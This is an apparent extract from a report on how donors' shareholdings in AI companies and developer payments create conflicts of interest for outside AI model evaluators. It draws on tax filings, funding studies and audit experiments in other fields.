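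## Donors' shares in AI companies that grant records leave out

Coefficient Giving's conflict policy covers its staff, but a donor's investments can create a much bigger conflict than an employee's friendships. Suppose the largest donor to Larkfield, the invented evaluator, owns $3 billion of shares in Corvane, whose models Larkfield tests. Grant records wouldn't normally show these shares. A reader would have to piece the information together from documents produced mainly for tax collection and investor protection.

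### From the donor list to the tax return

The reader would start with Larkfield's donor list. If the list names a person, the reader can search for that person's investments. If it names an intermediary, the reader would check the grant page next, which may identify whose money it was. But even Epoch AI, whose donor list is unusually detailed, publishes nothing about what its donors own, and none of the write-ups for the nine sampled grants to Apollo Research, Epoch AI and FAR.AI mentions a donor's shares.

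Most American charities file an annual return with the tax authority. Larger ones use Form 990, a public document that shows total donations, spending and senior pay. Charities list large donors on an attachment called Schedule B, but a public charity may remove their names and addresses from the copy it releases. Many charities need to list only donors who gave at least 2% of the year's contributions. If Larkfield raised $20 million, it might not have to name a $300,000 donor even to the tax authority.

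*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter *Inside the Black Box*, reports that revenue at Redwood Research, a lab that studies whether AI safety methods work, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The essay notes that the tax filing doesn't name the donors who stopped giving. Any public charity may withhold those names, so the omission doesn't mean Redwood is unusually secretive. The essay includes more detail from a funder, Open Philanthropy, whose grants database showed about $25 million for Redwood over the years.

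Apollo Research is harder to trace through tax records. Its former sponsor, Rethink Priorities, reported Apollo's early donations on its own return, and Apollo, as a company, doesn't file a Form 990.

Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, reveal much more. Their return, Form 990-PF, lists their grants, large contributors, and year-end investments. If a foundation owned Corvane shares directly, a reader could find the holding and its value there. But if it had invested through a venture fund, the return might show only the fund's name. The information is also old by the time it appears, since a foundation with the usual extension has until mid-November to report on the previous calendar year. Form 990-PF doesn't cover the family's own assets.

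Rich families can also give through a limited liability company (LLC), a private company that files no public charity return. If they gave through a donor-advised fund, the fund sponsor's Form 990 would list its grants to Larkfield, but not which donor advised them.

### What securities filings add

The reader could also look for a list of Corvane's shareholders, but a private company doesn't have to publish one. Outsiders mostly rely on announcements of funding rounds, in which the company chooses which investors to name. Sometimes a stake becomes public by accident. Fortune (2025) reported that FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had put $500 million into Anthropic and that its stake later sold for $884 million. These figures were available because FTX had collapsed and the proceeds went to repay its customers.

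A company that lists its shares in the United States has to reveal more in a registration statement, usually Form S-1. Anthropic's became public on 26 October 2026. According to Allocations, a platform for private investment funds, the ownership table in an S-1 covers officers, directors and holders of at least 5%. Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the listing could value the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Even at the lower figure, an investor could own $70 billion of Anthropic without reaching the 5% threshold.

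The 5% rule also applies only to voting shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a separate class of non-voting shares, held mainly by strategic business partners.

A prospectus must also name existing shareholders who sell in the offering, however small their stake. But these shareholders sold only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares on offer, according to Anthropic (2026). At $83 a share, those were worth about $2 billion, a tiny part of the company.

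The listing adds one new source, Form 13F, on which investment managers with at least $100 million in listed American shares must report their holdings every quarter. The rule can apply to a foundation or a family's LLC that invests its own money, so the form might reveal a stake that no tax return shows. Someone who manages only their own money, in their own name, doesn't have to file. The first reports that could include Anthropic are due in February 2027.

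### A Coefficient Giving grant traced to Moskovitz and Tuna

Epoch AI lists a general-support grant of $4,132,488 from Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, publishes the same grant on its own site, so readers can tell that it supplied the money.

That step doesn't work for every Coefficient grant, because more than $200 million of the over $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025 came from donors other than Good Ventures. Epoch's list doesn't show whose money paid for the $22.7 million grant of October 2026. Good Ventures is the best guess, partly because much of the outside money has gone to other causes. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes Coefficient as saying it had raised more than $300 million from other donors in recent years for global health and wellbeing.

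Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Anthropic named him in its announcement. The records of the $4.1 million grant omit his investment, although Epoch publishes benchmark scores for Anthropic's models. In her interview with Stanford PACS, Tuna discussed Coefficient's AI work, including its funding for tests of dangerous abilities, but did not mention any AI holdings.

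Whether public records show the couple's current Anthropic shares depends on who holds them. Good Ventures operates through both a foundation and an LLC, according to InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles nonprofits and their donors. If the foundation holds the shares, its Form 990-PF should show them. If the LLC holds them, no public tax return will, though a Form 13F might from 2027. If Moskovitz kept them in his own name, the S-1 had to mention him only if he owned more than 5%, held a senior position at Anthropic or sold shares in the offering. A reader can trace the grant to someone who bought Anthropic shares in 2021, but the grant records don't show how many he owns today.

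### A Survival and Flourishing Fund grant traced to Tallinn

Epoch AI's list includes $195,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in May 2026 and $451,000 in October. It separately records Jaan Tallinn's $600,000 gift through a donor-advised fund. A reader who doesn't know the field could take Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for unrelated donors.

The fund named Tallinn as the only donor in its 2025 round. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety* copies the fund's record of a $1 million grant in 2024 to a nonprofit that works on AI risk. That record also lists Tallinn as the source. If he also funded Epoch's two grants in 2026, he has given Epoch about $1.25 million, less than half of which appears in the entry under his own name.

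Tallinn's AI investments are also easy to find, though not in the grant records. He was an early investor in DeepMind, now part of Google's parent company, according to Fortune (2020), and he led Anthropic's 2021 round. He has been unusually open about his investments online, describing his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. Asked before the listing whether he had taken any profit out of Anthropic, he replied that the difficulty of selling was a big constraint on his giving. He also said that about half of his philanthropy is missing from the fund's list of grants.

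The record of the $1 million grant lists the round, the source and the receiving charity, but not the source's holdings in AI companies. Listing those holdings would be more useful for METR, another group that the fund has recommended to Tallinn. METR refuses gifts from Anthropic's employees, but its published rules allow it to take money from Tallinn, one of Anthropic's first investors, whose stake could be worth far more than an employee's.

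The current size of Tallinn's stake is as hard to determine as Moskovitz's. A stake below 5% could be worth billions of dollars without appearing in the S-1.

### New money from Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Staff had few earlier chances to sell their shares. The main one was in February, when Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion worth. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. Many staff care about AI safety, so evaluators are natural recipients for some of the proceeds.

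The seven founders have far more to give, and all have pledged 80% of their stakes to philanthropy. Sataua put their combined holding at about 1.69 billion shares and the pledge at $79.4 billion, using the last private share price. At the offering price of $83, the pledge would be worth about $112 billion, more than 20 times what Coefficient had directed in total by the time it changed its name. Less than a thousandth of the pledge would match the commitments METR raised in six months of 2026.

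Anthropic's S-1 describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, and does not specify timing or recipients. The founders may give through charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles, which differ greatly in how much a reader could later find out about the gifts.

| Route for a founder's or employee's gift | Name the evaluator would probably list | Where a reader could find the link to Anthropic |
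|---|---|---|
| Direct gift | The donor's | On the list, if the reader recognises the name |
| Private foundation | The foundation's | Form 990-PF, which names large contributors and lists investments |
| Donor-advised fund | The sponsor's, or the donor's with permission | Only in what the donor or evaluator chooses to publish |
| Pooled fund run by an intermediary | The intermediary's | Only if the intermediary names its donors |
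| LLC | The company's | Possibly Form 13F, if it still holds enough listed shares |

Donors can also combine these routes. Suppose an engineer at Corvane puts $5 million of Corvane shares into a donor-advised fund, and the sponsor sells them. She advises the sponsor to send $1 million to a pooled fund for AI safety, and a year later its managers grant $1 million to Larkfield. Everyone's filings are accurate, but no public document connects Larkfield with Corvane.

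The engineer may be using a donor-advised fund for tax reasons rather than to hide anything. American donors can avoid capital gains tax by giving away shares that have risen in value, and a donor-advised fund lets them take the tax deduction immediately and choose the charities later. Federal law sets no deadline for paying the money out. Larkfield might receive money from Corvane shares in 2032, long after the engineer has left the company and forgotten which shares funded the grant.

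An Anthropic founder could also give away most of their shares and still help control the company. The seven founders control 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder vote through a company they jointly own, and each can stay in that company while keeping only 2% of the shares they held at the listing. A disclosure that covered only shareholdings would reflect the founder's smaller financial stake but not this control, so it would understate the conflict.

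Intermediaries will probably handle much of the new money. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reported that people expect Coefficient to be one of the two main vehicles for it, alongside the OpenAI Foundation. "Coefficient Giving" on Epoch's donor list has so far mostly meant money from Moskovitz and Tuna, but in a few years the same entry could mean money from Anthropic employees. Coefficient could prevent confusion by stating on each grant page which donors paid, or at least what share of the money came from people with a stake in an AI company.

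Transformer quotes Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, as writing that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review it. METR told Transformer in March 2026 that it refused money from AI company executives and from people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, so it must have published its wider ban on gifts from AI company staff later. Transformer found no published policy on such gifts at FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety or MIRI.

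### The charge that investors fund the watchdogs

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that the organisations checking AI companies depend on a few funders who are closely tied to those companies, especially Anthropic. It cites SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, as an example. The essay identifies Tallinn as the group's main funder and reports that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board.

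Other sources support several of the essay's main facts. METR discloses that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and Fortune reported in February 2025 that Anthropic had hired him. Open Philanthropy's grant records support the figure of about $1.5 million for METR's predecessor in 2022. Coefficient has acknowledged holding "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding".

Other claims in the essay are wrong or too strong. It puts Coefficient's giving across all causes since 2011 at $336 million, but Coefficient gave roughly three times that in 2025 alone. The writer seems to have reused the essay's earlier total for AI safety. The essay then values the Anthropic founders' pledge at $37.8 billion and calls it about seven times the $336 million, when it would be more than 100 times. It also claims that no mechanism exists to stop Karnofsky's job from influencing Coefficient's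 grants, which overlooks Coefficient's internal conflict-of-interest policy.

Some claims about Tallinn, such as that he attends Anthropic's board meetings as an observer, are harder to confirm from primary documents. An S-1 has to list directors, but an observer has no vote and isn't a director.

The essay also omits evidence that supports its argument. It connects Coefficient to Anthropic through Karnofsky's marriage and job, but doesn't mention that Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of the grants, invested in Anthropic. It presents METR as having avoided the usual funders, although METR credits the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the essay describes as backed by Tallinn.

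Some critics worry more about which groups get funded. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests", Transformer reported. By choosing whom to fund, donors with shares in AI companies could shape the field without asking an evaluator to soften a report. Tallinn, however, was the donor behind the fund's 2025 award to MIRI, which warns that the technology Anthropic is building could be catastrophic. His grants show that owning shares in an AI company doesn't always stop a donor from funding its harshest critics, but he is only one investor, and hundreds of newly rich employees may act differently.

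These ties are public, and the essay concedes that "none of this is secret", which is a good answer to an accusation of concealment. But to see the connection, a reader of Epoch's donor list has to know that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes Tallinn's money and that Tallinn invested in Anthropic. Transformer handled its own ties better. It disclosed in brackets that Coefficient is its main funder, in the same sentence that first discussed Coefficient's history. When it realised it had left out a Longview Philanthropy donation to its publisher, it added the disclosure with a dated note.

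Defenders can also point to critical findings about Anthropic, the company in which the donor invested. METR, partly funded by an Anthropic investor, published its harsh review of Anthropic's risk report. SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's rating three times according to the essay, although the scores it quotes (2.2, 1.9 and 1.7 out of 5) show only two drops. A harsh report on OpenAI would be much weaker evidence, since it might help an investor in Anthropic. But nobody can observe what these evaluators would have written with other donors, and SaferAI still ranked Anthropic first.

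Evaluators could spare readers most of this research. Larkfield could ask everyone who gives more than, say, $70,000 whether they have a large stake in a company it tests, not counting index funds, and publish the answer beside the gift. It could ask intermediaries the same question about the donors behind each grant. Some donors would refuse to answer, and Larkfield could publish their refusals.

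## Counting the funders behind published model evaluations

To find out whether the same few funders pay for most of the outside tests that AI companies cite, someone has to go through the companies' reports and count how many tests each funder paid for. Tracing one grant to its source gives information about only one evaluator.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 ICML conference, linked every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation responsible for it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, meaning that the company tested its own model. That leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or roughly two per card. The policies of METR, FAR.AI and others on taking company money therefore affect less than a third of the evaluations, since the company's own employees carried out the rest.

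The same few organisations did the outside evaluations for different developers. This is a problem even if nobody is biased. If Larkfield, the invented evaluator, tests models for four companies and has a poor method for detecting deception, four system cards share the same weakness. Some evaluators also received funding from developers they helped evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders repeatedly supported the evaluators, and the funding was significantly more concentrated than it would be if allocated by chance.

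### What the coding rules could change

Only the study's abstract seems to be public. It names no funders or evaluators, and it doesn't give the coding rules or the statistical test, or say how the study treated evaluators that disclose nothing. The recurring philanthropic funders probably include Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which between them have supported Apollo Research, Epoch AI, FAR.AI and METR, but this is a guess based on donor lists.

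Even the 68% depends on what counts as internal or external. OpenAI ran the test behind o3's announced FrontierMath score, but Epoch AI wrote the benchmark. A coder could call this evaluation internal because OpenAI ran it, or external because Epoch AI designed it. What counts as one evaluation is also unclear. Some recent system cards describe dozens of tests, so an average of seven per card suggests that the researchers grouped tests together.

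The finding that some developers fund their own evaluators depends on what counts as funding. METR refuses fees but accepts free tokens from six companies, so it counts as developer-funded only if funding includes tokens as well as cash.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) state such a choice openly in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. They examined who controls the computing, data, money and model access behind 12 African AI evaluation projects. They coded a resource as under the evaluator's control if the provider couldn't withdraw it at will during the funded period. By this rule, a philanthropic grant is under the evaluator's control, while computing credits from a company are only partly so. The distinction is sensible, but it ignores what happens when a grant runs out. An evaluator funded entirely by two-year grants from one foundation would look independent under this rule, even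 though a count of funders would show it to be highly dependent.

### What "more concentrated than chance" means

In a small field, funding can look concentrated by chance. Suppose there are four evaluators, each with one main funder, and four foundations that could fill that role. One of these, the invented Ashby Foundation, funds three of the evaluators. To judge whether this is surprising, imagine that each evaluator got its funder at random, with every foundation equally likely.

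There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible outcomes. In four of them, one foundation funds all four evaluators. In another 48, one foundation funds exactly three, because there are four choices for the foundation, four for the evaluator it doesn't fund, and three for that evaluator's funder. So some foundation funds at least three evaluators in 52 of the 256 outcomes, or about 20%, and Ashby's position could easily be due to luck.

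Now suppose there are eight evaluators and Ashby funds six of them. Its share is still three quarters, but random draws would give some foundation six or more evaluators in only 1,108 of 65,536 outcomes, or 1.7%. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance would produce something at least as extreme less than 5% of the time, so this result would be significant.

The ICML result presumably comes from a larger calculation of this kind, and its meaning depends on the odds the researchers assumed for each funder. Equal odds are unrealistic because some foundations have far more money than others. Suppose Ashby is so rich that each evaluator has a 50% chance of drawing it, and the other three foundations split the remaining 50% equally. The probability that some foundation funds at least six of the eight evaluators then rises to about 15%, so that outcome would not be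 statistically significant. Coefficient Giving is much larger than most AI safety funders, so a test that assumed equal odds might only have confirmed that funders differ in size.

Repeated evaluators can also distort such a test. Suppose the eight items are evaluations in system cards instead of organisations, and Larkfield did six of them. If Ashby funds Larkfield, it is behind at least six of the eight. A test that treated these as eight separate draws would still give 1.7%, although the pattern could result from a single grant. Since the study found that evaluators recur, a good test would draw funders once per evaluator, not once per evaluation. It is unclear from the abstract which method the study used.

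However, a significance test only addresses whether luck could explain the concentration. If six evaluators depend on Ashby, they are equally exposed to its preferences whether that dependence arose through luck, wealth or a deliberate plan. For a reader worried about independence, the size of the share matters more than its statistical significance, and the abstract doesn't give the share.

### Money that the count misses

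Undisclosed funding could make a funder's measured share too high or too low. Suppose Ashby openly funds four of the eight evaluators, two others name different funders, and two disclose no funders. If researchers leave out the last two, Ashby's share is four of six, or 67%. If they assume those two have other funders, it is 50%. If Ashby funds both, the true share is 75%.

According to the ICML abstract, the visible network reflects only what evaluators and funders disclose. Funders that publish their grants, as Coefficient does, will show up reliably. A donor who gives through an LLC may not show up at all, which would make Coefficient's share look too large. But a donor who appears under several names makes the field look less concentrated than it is. Counting Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as separate funders of Epoch AI could have this effect. Small gifts, such as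 those below Epoch AI's $70,000 threshold, are also missing.

The researchers may also have counted how often each funder appears instead of how much it gives. A count weighted by money couldn't fully cover METR, which lists no amounts, but it could give very different results. Brundage and colleagues put UK AISI's budget at £66 million a year, so the British government might be the largest funder by amount even though it would be one of many in a count of names.

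### Outside tests that companies don't cite

A system card includes only the outside tests that the company chose to mention. The company usually also had a say in whether a test happened. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), independent evaluations take place mainly when frontier companies opt in or ask for them.

There is much more outside testing than the figure of two tests per system card suggests. Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, covering March 2023 to August 2026, for *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. Reports and evaluations are different units, so these 449 reports aren't directly comparable with the 166 evaluations.

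*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, another ICML study, found something similar for bias, privacy, environmental impact and labour. It examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 outside sources, and found that the developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, while outsiders covered these subjects more broadly. Much of the outside work probably has different funders, such as universities and public research councils, so the concentration in the system cards may partly reflect whom companies choose to work with. That would still matter, because companies use those evaluators' findings to support a release.

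### What evaluation reports disclose

Few evaluators disclose their conflicts of interest in their own reports, where readers would most naturally look for them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) drew on 25 papers about AI evaluation to list the background information a report should give. It then scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive) on each item. Thirteen reports came from developers and seven from outside evaluators: three from METR, one from Apollo Research, and three from UK AISI (two of them written with its American counterpart). The averages below for the two groups are calculated from the individual reports' scores.

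| Item | All 20 reports | 13 from developers | 7 from outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.43 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| Who they were | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| What access and resources they had | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Integrity (selection, conflicts and pay) | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0 |

Twelve reports gave some information about the evaluators' expertise, but only three described the evaluators' backgrounds, which would help a reader spot a former employee of the company. Only three covered how the developer or evaluator chose the people involved, what conflicts they had, or what contracts governed the work, and these mostly discussed people hired to provide a human baseline (a score to compare with the model's) rather than the evaluation team.

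All three of those reports came from developers, one from Cohere and two from Google. All seven outside reports scored zero on integrity.

Staufer and colleagues scored only how thoroughly reports covered each item. A report that didn't mention the subject scored zero, even if the evaluator had no conflict to declare or explained its funding on its website. A report that described a serious conflict in detail could earn full marks. The sample was also small, and they chose it for its focus on frontier systems rather than at random.

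Disclosure has improved at some evaluators since then, as with METR's note on its staff's social ties and Epoch AI's notes beside its FrontierMath scores. Nobody seems to have repeated the count on reports from 2026 to see whether these are exceptions.

Academic papers offer a simple model for disclosing funding. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a paper on how to report AI test results, ends with a funding statement. In it, one author acknowledges a Google fellowship and another thanks Google's TPU Research Cloud for computing. Readers can quickly see that an AI company supported two of the authors.

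Staufer and colleagues propose a longer checklist, under which evaluators would disclose their relationships with the developer, earlier payments from it, financial interests, and steps taken to limit conflicts. Evaluators would also disclose how they were paid, whether any of the pay depended on performance, and what the contract stopped them from saying. Larkfield could cover much of this in three sentences: "Corvane paid us a fixed fee of $400,000 for this test, our third contract with it this year. One of our six testers worked at Corvane until 2024 and did not help write the findings. Corvane could remove confidential details but not conclusions."

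That would take little time, so the effort involved probably isn't the only reason evaluators usually leave it out. Staufer and colleagues also interviewed people who commission, write or study evaluations, and one who develops them at an AI company attributed such gaps to time pressure and a belief that technical details are enough to show a test's quality. Evaluators also had little outside pressure to do more. Only eight of the 21 governance frameworks in the study, which included laws, voluntary standards and companies' own policies, called for reporting on integrity.

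### Why counts can't measure influence

Counting funders can reveal that one foundation supports most of a field, or that an evaluator takes money from its clients. Researchers could repeat the count each year to see whether the field is becoming more dependent on particular funders. But these counts can't show whether any funder changed a finding.

The same limit applies to maps of personal ties. Bak-Coleman drew one for the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 members, linking them to companies, charities, billionaires and one another. It shows connections that a count of funders would miss. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the forum member Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to make the map and says it is far from exhaustive. It also has no baseline, and any small profession would look densely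 connected if someone drew a line for every former job. The map doesn't show which ties affect someone's judgement.

Bak-Coleman relies less on proof of influence than on METR's own test for conflicts, under which a conflict exists if a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Counts and maps are useful evidence under that test, because a reader's trust can reasonably depend on who pays and who used to work where. They are much weaker evidence that an evaluator's reports are wrong.

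To look for influence, researchers would have to connect funding to results, and the Belfer Center data would be a good start. Casper and colleagues identified 1,120 findings in their 449 reports and classed 211 as adverse, meaning they might indicate a safety hazard. Their summary doesn't break the findings down by funder, but someone could record for each one whether the developer had paid the evaluator.

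Suppose such a count showed that 15% of paid evaluators' findings were adverse, compared with 25% for unpaid ones. The gap could mean that paid evaluators are more lenient, or that companies hire evaluators mainly for their safest models while unpaid evaluators concentrate on models with weak safeguards. Paid evaluators may also get deeper access and so find more problems, in which case the gap could understate any leniency. Comparing evaluators who tested the same model with the same access would help, but a convincing answer would require someone to assign evaluators at random, and companies currently choose them.

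## Experiments on auditor pay and disclosure in other fields

Nobody seems to have published a study that compares company-paid and independently funded evaluators on the same AI models. Brundage and colleagues considered several ways to pay AI auditors other than charging the audited company. They found little evidence on how well any of them works, and recommended more research rather than a particular payment model.

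The closest studies of AI research don't measure whether funding skews findings. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that 12% of industry-funded AI papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funders and 2% of unfunded papers. But citation rates don't show whether a paper favors its funder. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) covers research on language technology, but its evidence that money skews findings comes from medicine and nutrition.

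### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to submit a yearly pollution audit. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee, as an AI company does when it hires an outside tester. Among other safeguards, an auditing firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports.

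Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative for two years in partnership with the regulator. Auditors and factories had told the researchers that a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably making up at least some of their readings.

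The researchers took 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
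4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers back-checked some of these plants too, to compare the auditors' reports with the actual pollution under each system.

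| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the legal limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors wrongly put within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

Where plants hired their own auditors, the reported dust readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded it, but back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement can't be explained by more honest firms joining the new system.

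Pollution also fell at the plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants probably responded most because they had the most to fear from truthful reports. The regulator seldom took severe action against mild offenders, but it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit.

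Because the researchers introduced the four parts as a package, they can't tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, for instance, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the readings. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise that comparison.

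### Refusing fees when the company still picks the tester

The Gujarat experiment bears most directly on no-industry-money policies, but it supports them only in part, because an evaluator that refuses fees adopts only part of the new system. If donors pay for Larkfield, the invented evaluator, to test a model from the invented company Corvane, Corvane can still choose a more lenient evaluator next time, and nobody repeats Larkfield's tests to check its results. Duflo and colleagues warn that paying auditors from a pool without assigning them would leave plants free to shop for a favourable one. The 80% drop in false reports is therefore not an estimate of the effect of refusing fees alone. Proposals for a pooled fund for AI evaluators would come closer to the Gujarat system if the fund also chose the tester.

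AI evaluators also start from a better position than Gujarat's auditors did. Dozens of little-known firms competed to sell the state's factories a report that even the regulator considered useless, so there was much false reporting to remove. METR and Apollo Research publish detailed work under their own names, and a fabricated result could ruin them. Duflo and colleagues think auditors in concentrated markets have stronger reasons to protect their reputations but, citing recent American history, doubt this is enough without a regulator. In AI, the likely problem is softened judgement rather than invented numbers, so changing who pays might bring only a small improvement.

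Random assignment would be much harder to copy. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model for scheming, and an evaluator needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need this kind of familiarity, as in financial audits. A bigger obstacle is that an AI company can in most cases legally turn away an evaluator it dislikes, whereas Gujarat could close a factory that didn't submit an audit. Even so, roughly 30% of the plants in the Gujarat study filed no report in a given year.

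Evaluators could adopt back-checks without waiting for a law. A donor could pay a second evaluator to repeat one in five of Larkfield's tests, chosen only after Larkfield had submitted its results. This would work well for a benchmark with a fixed answer key, but less well for a review of a company's safety argument, because two competent reviewers can disagree without either having been lenient. The second evaluator would also need Corvane's permission to test an unreleased model.

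There is less evidence for revenue caps. The closest comparison is a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, which looked at two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This supports the idea behind a cap, that the amount of money matters as well as its source. It doesn't show whether FAR.AI's 10% cap is low enough, or whether a cap on each client would work better than one on all clients combined.

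### Company sponsorship of drug studies

Medicine has much more data on whether findings favour the funder. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., Cochrane, 2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. It reported the differences as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independently funded studies had a favourable result, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

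| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored vs other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 | Not given in the summary |

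The sponsored studies did at least as well as the others on standard checks of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the bias came from something these checks miss. Medical Xpress (2017) lists some possibilities, including how a sponsor frames the question, which results it reports, and the "spin" it puts on them. AI evaluators make similar choices when they decide which dangers to look for and how to describe a failure to find one. A careful reader of the methods section might see nothing wrong, which is an argument for disclosing company money as well as for refusing it.

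However, the review is weakest on the question closest to AI safety testing. Larkfield tests whether Corvane's model is dangerous, which is more like studying a drug's harms than studying whether it works. Only four papers compared findings on harms, and their combined result gives almost no information about the effect of sponsorship. It is compatible with sponsored studies reporting favourable findings anywhere from about a third less often than other studies to nearly three times as often.

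The comparison is also observational. Companies may sponsor trials of drugs that already look likely to succeed, which would produce some of the gap even if the trials were unbiased. In many sponsored studies, the company also ran the trial itself. The review is therefore better evidence for distrusting companies' tests of their own models, which make up most of the evaluations in system cards, than for distrusting paid outside evaluators.

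### Disclosure that made advice worse

Disclosure is the cheapest of the three instruments, but it backfired in some laboratory experiments. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had volunteers estimate the value of a jar of coins and paid them more for accurate estimates. An advisor with better information about the jar gave each estimator a suggestion. Some advisors earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the researchers told only some estimators about this conflict.

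Advisors with a conflict of interest exaggerated more when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators didn't discount the advice enough to compensate, so they earned less than estimators who had received no warning. In an invented example, an advisor might suggest $24 for a jar containing $20 when the conflict is secret, but $30 when it is disclosed. An estimator who subtracts $4 from the second figure guesses $26, which is further from the true value than the $24 guessed by someone who doesn't know about the conflict and accepts the advice.

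Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, describe a later study with house prices in Pittsburgh that had very similar results. They offer two explanations. Advisors may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect listeners to apply, or they may feel free to mislead someone who has had fair warning. Their follow-up work supported the second explanation more clearly, because people judged biased advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. The first explanation had mixed support. Many of the advisors who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group held back because they expected listeners to dismiss an obvious exaggeration.

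Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving advice. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people chose between two dice with different prizes, and some advisors gained only if the person they advised picked the worse die. Of those who received bad advice, 52% followed it when the advisor didn't disclose the conflict, and 81% when the advisor did. After disclosure, people trusted the advice less but felt uncomfortable refusing it, since refusing would imply that the advisor was corrupt. They were much less likely to follow bad advice if a third party told them about the conflict privately, or if they could choose out of the advisor's sight.

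### Later tests of the backfire effect

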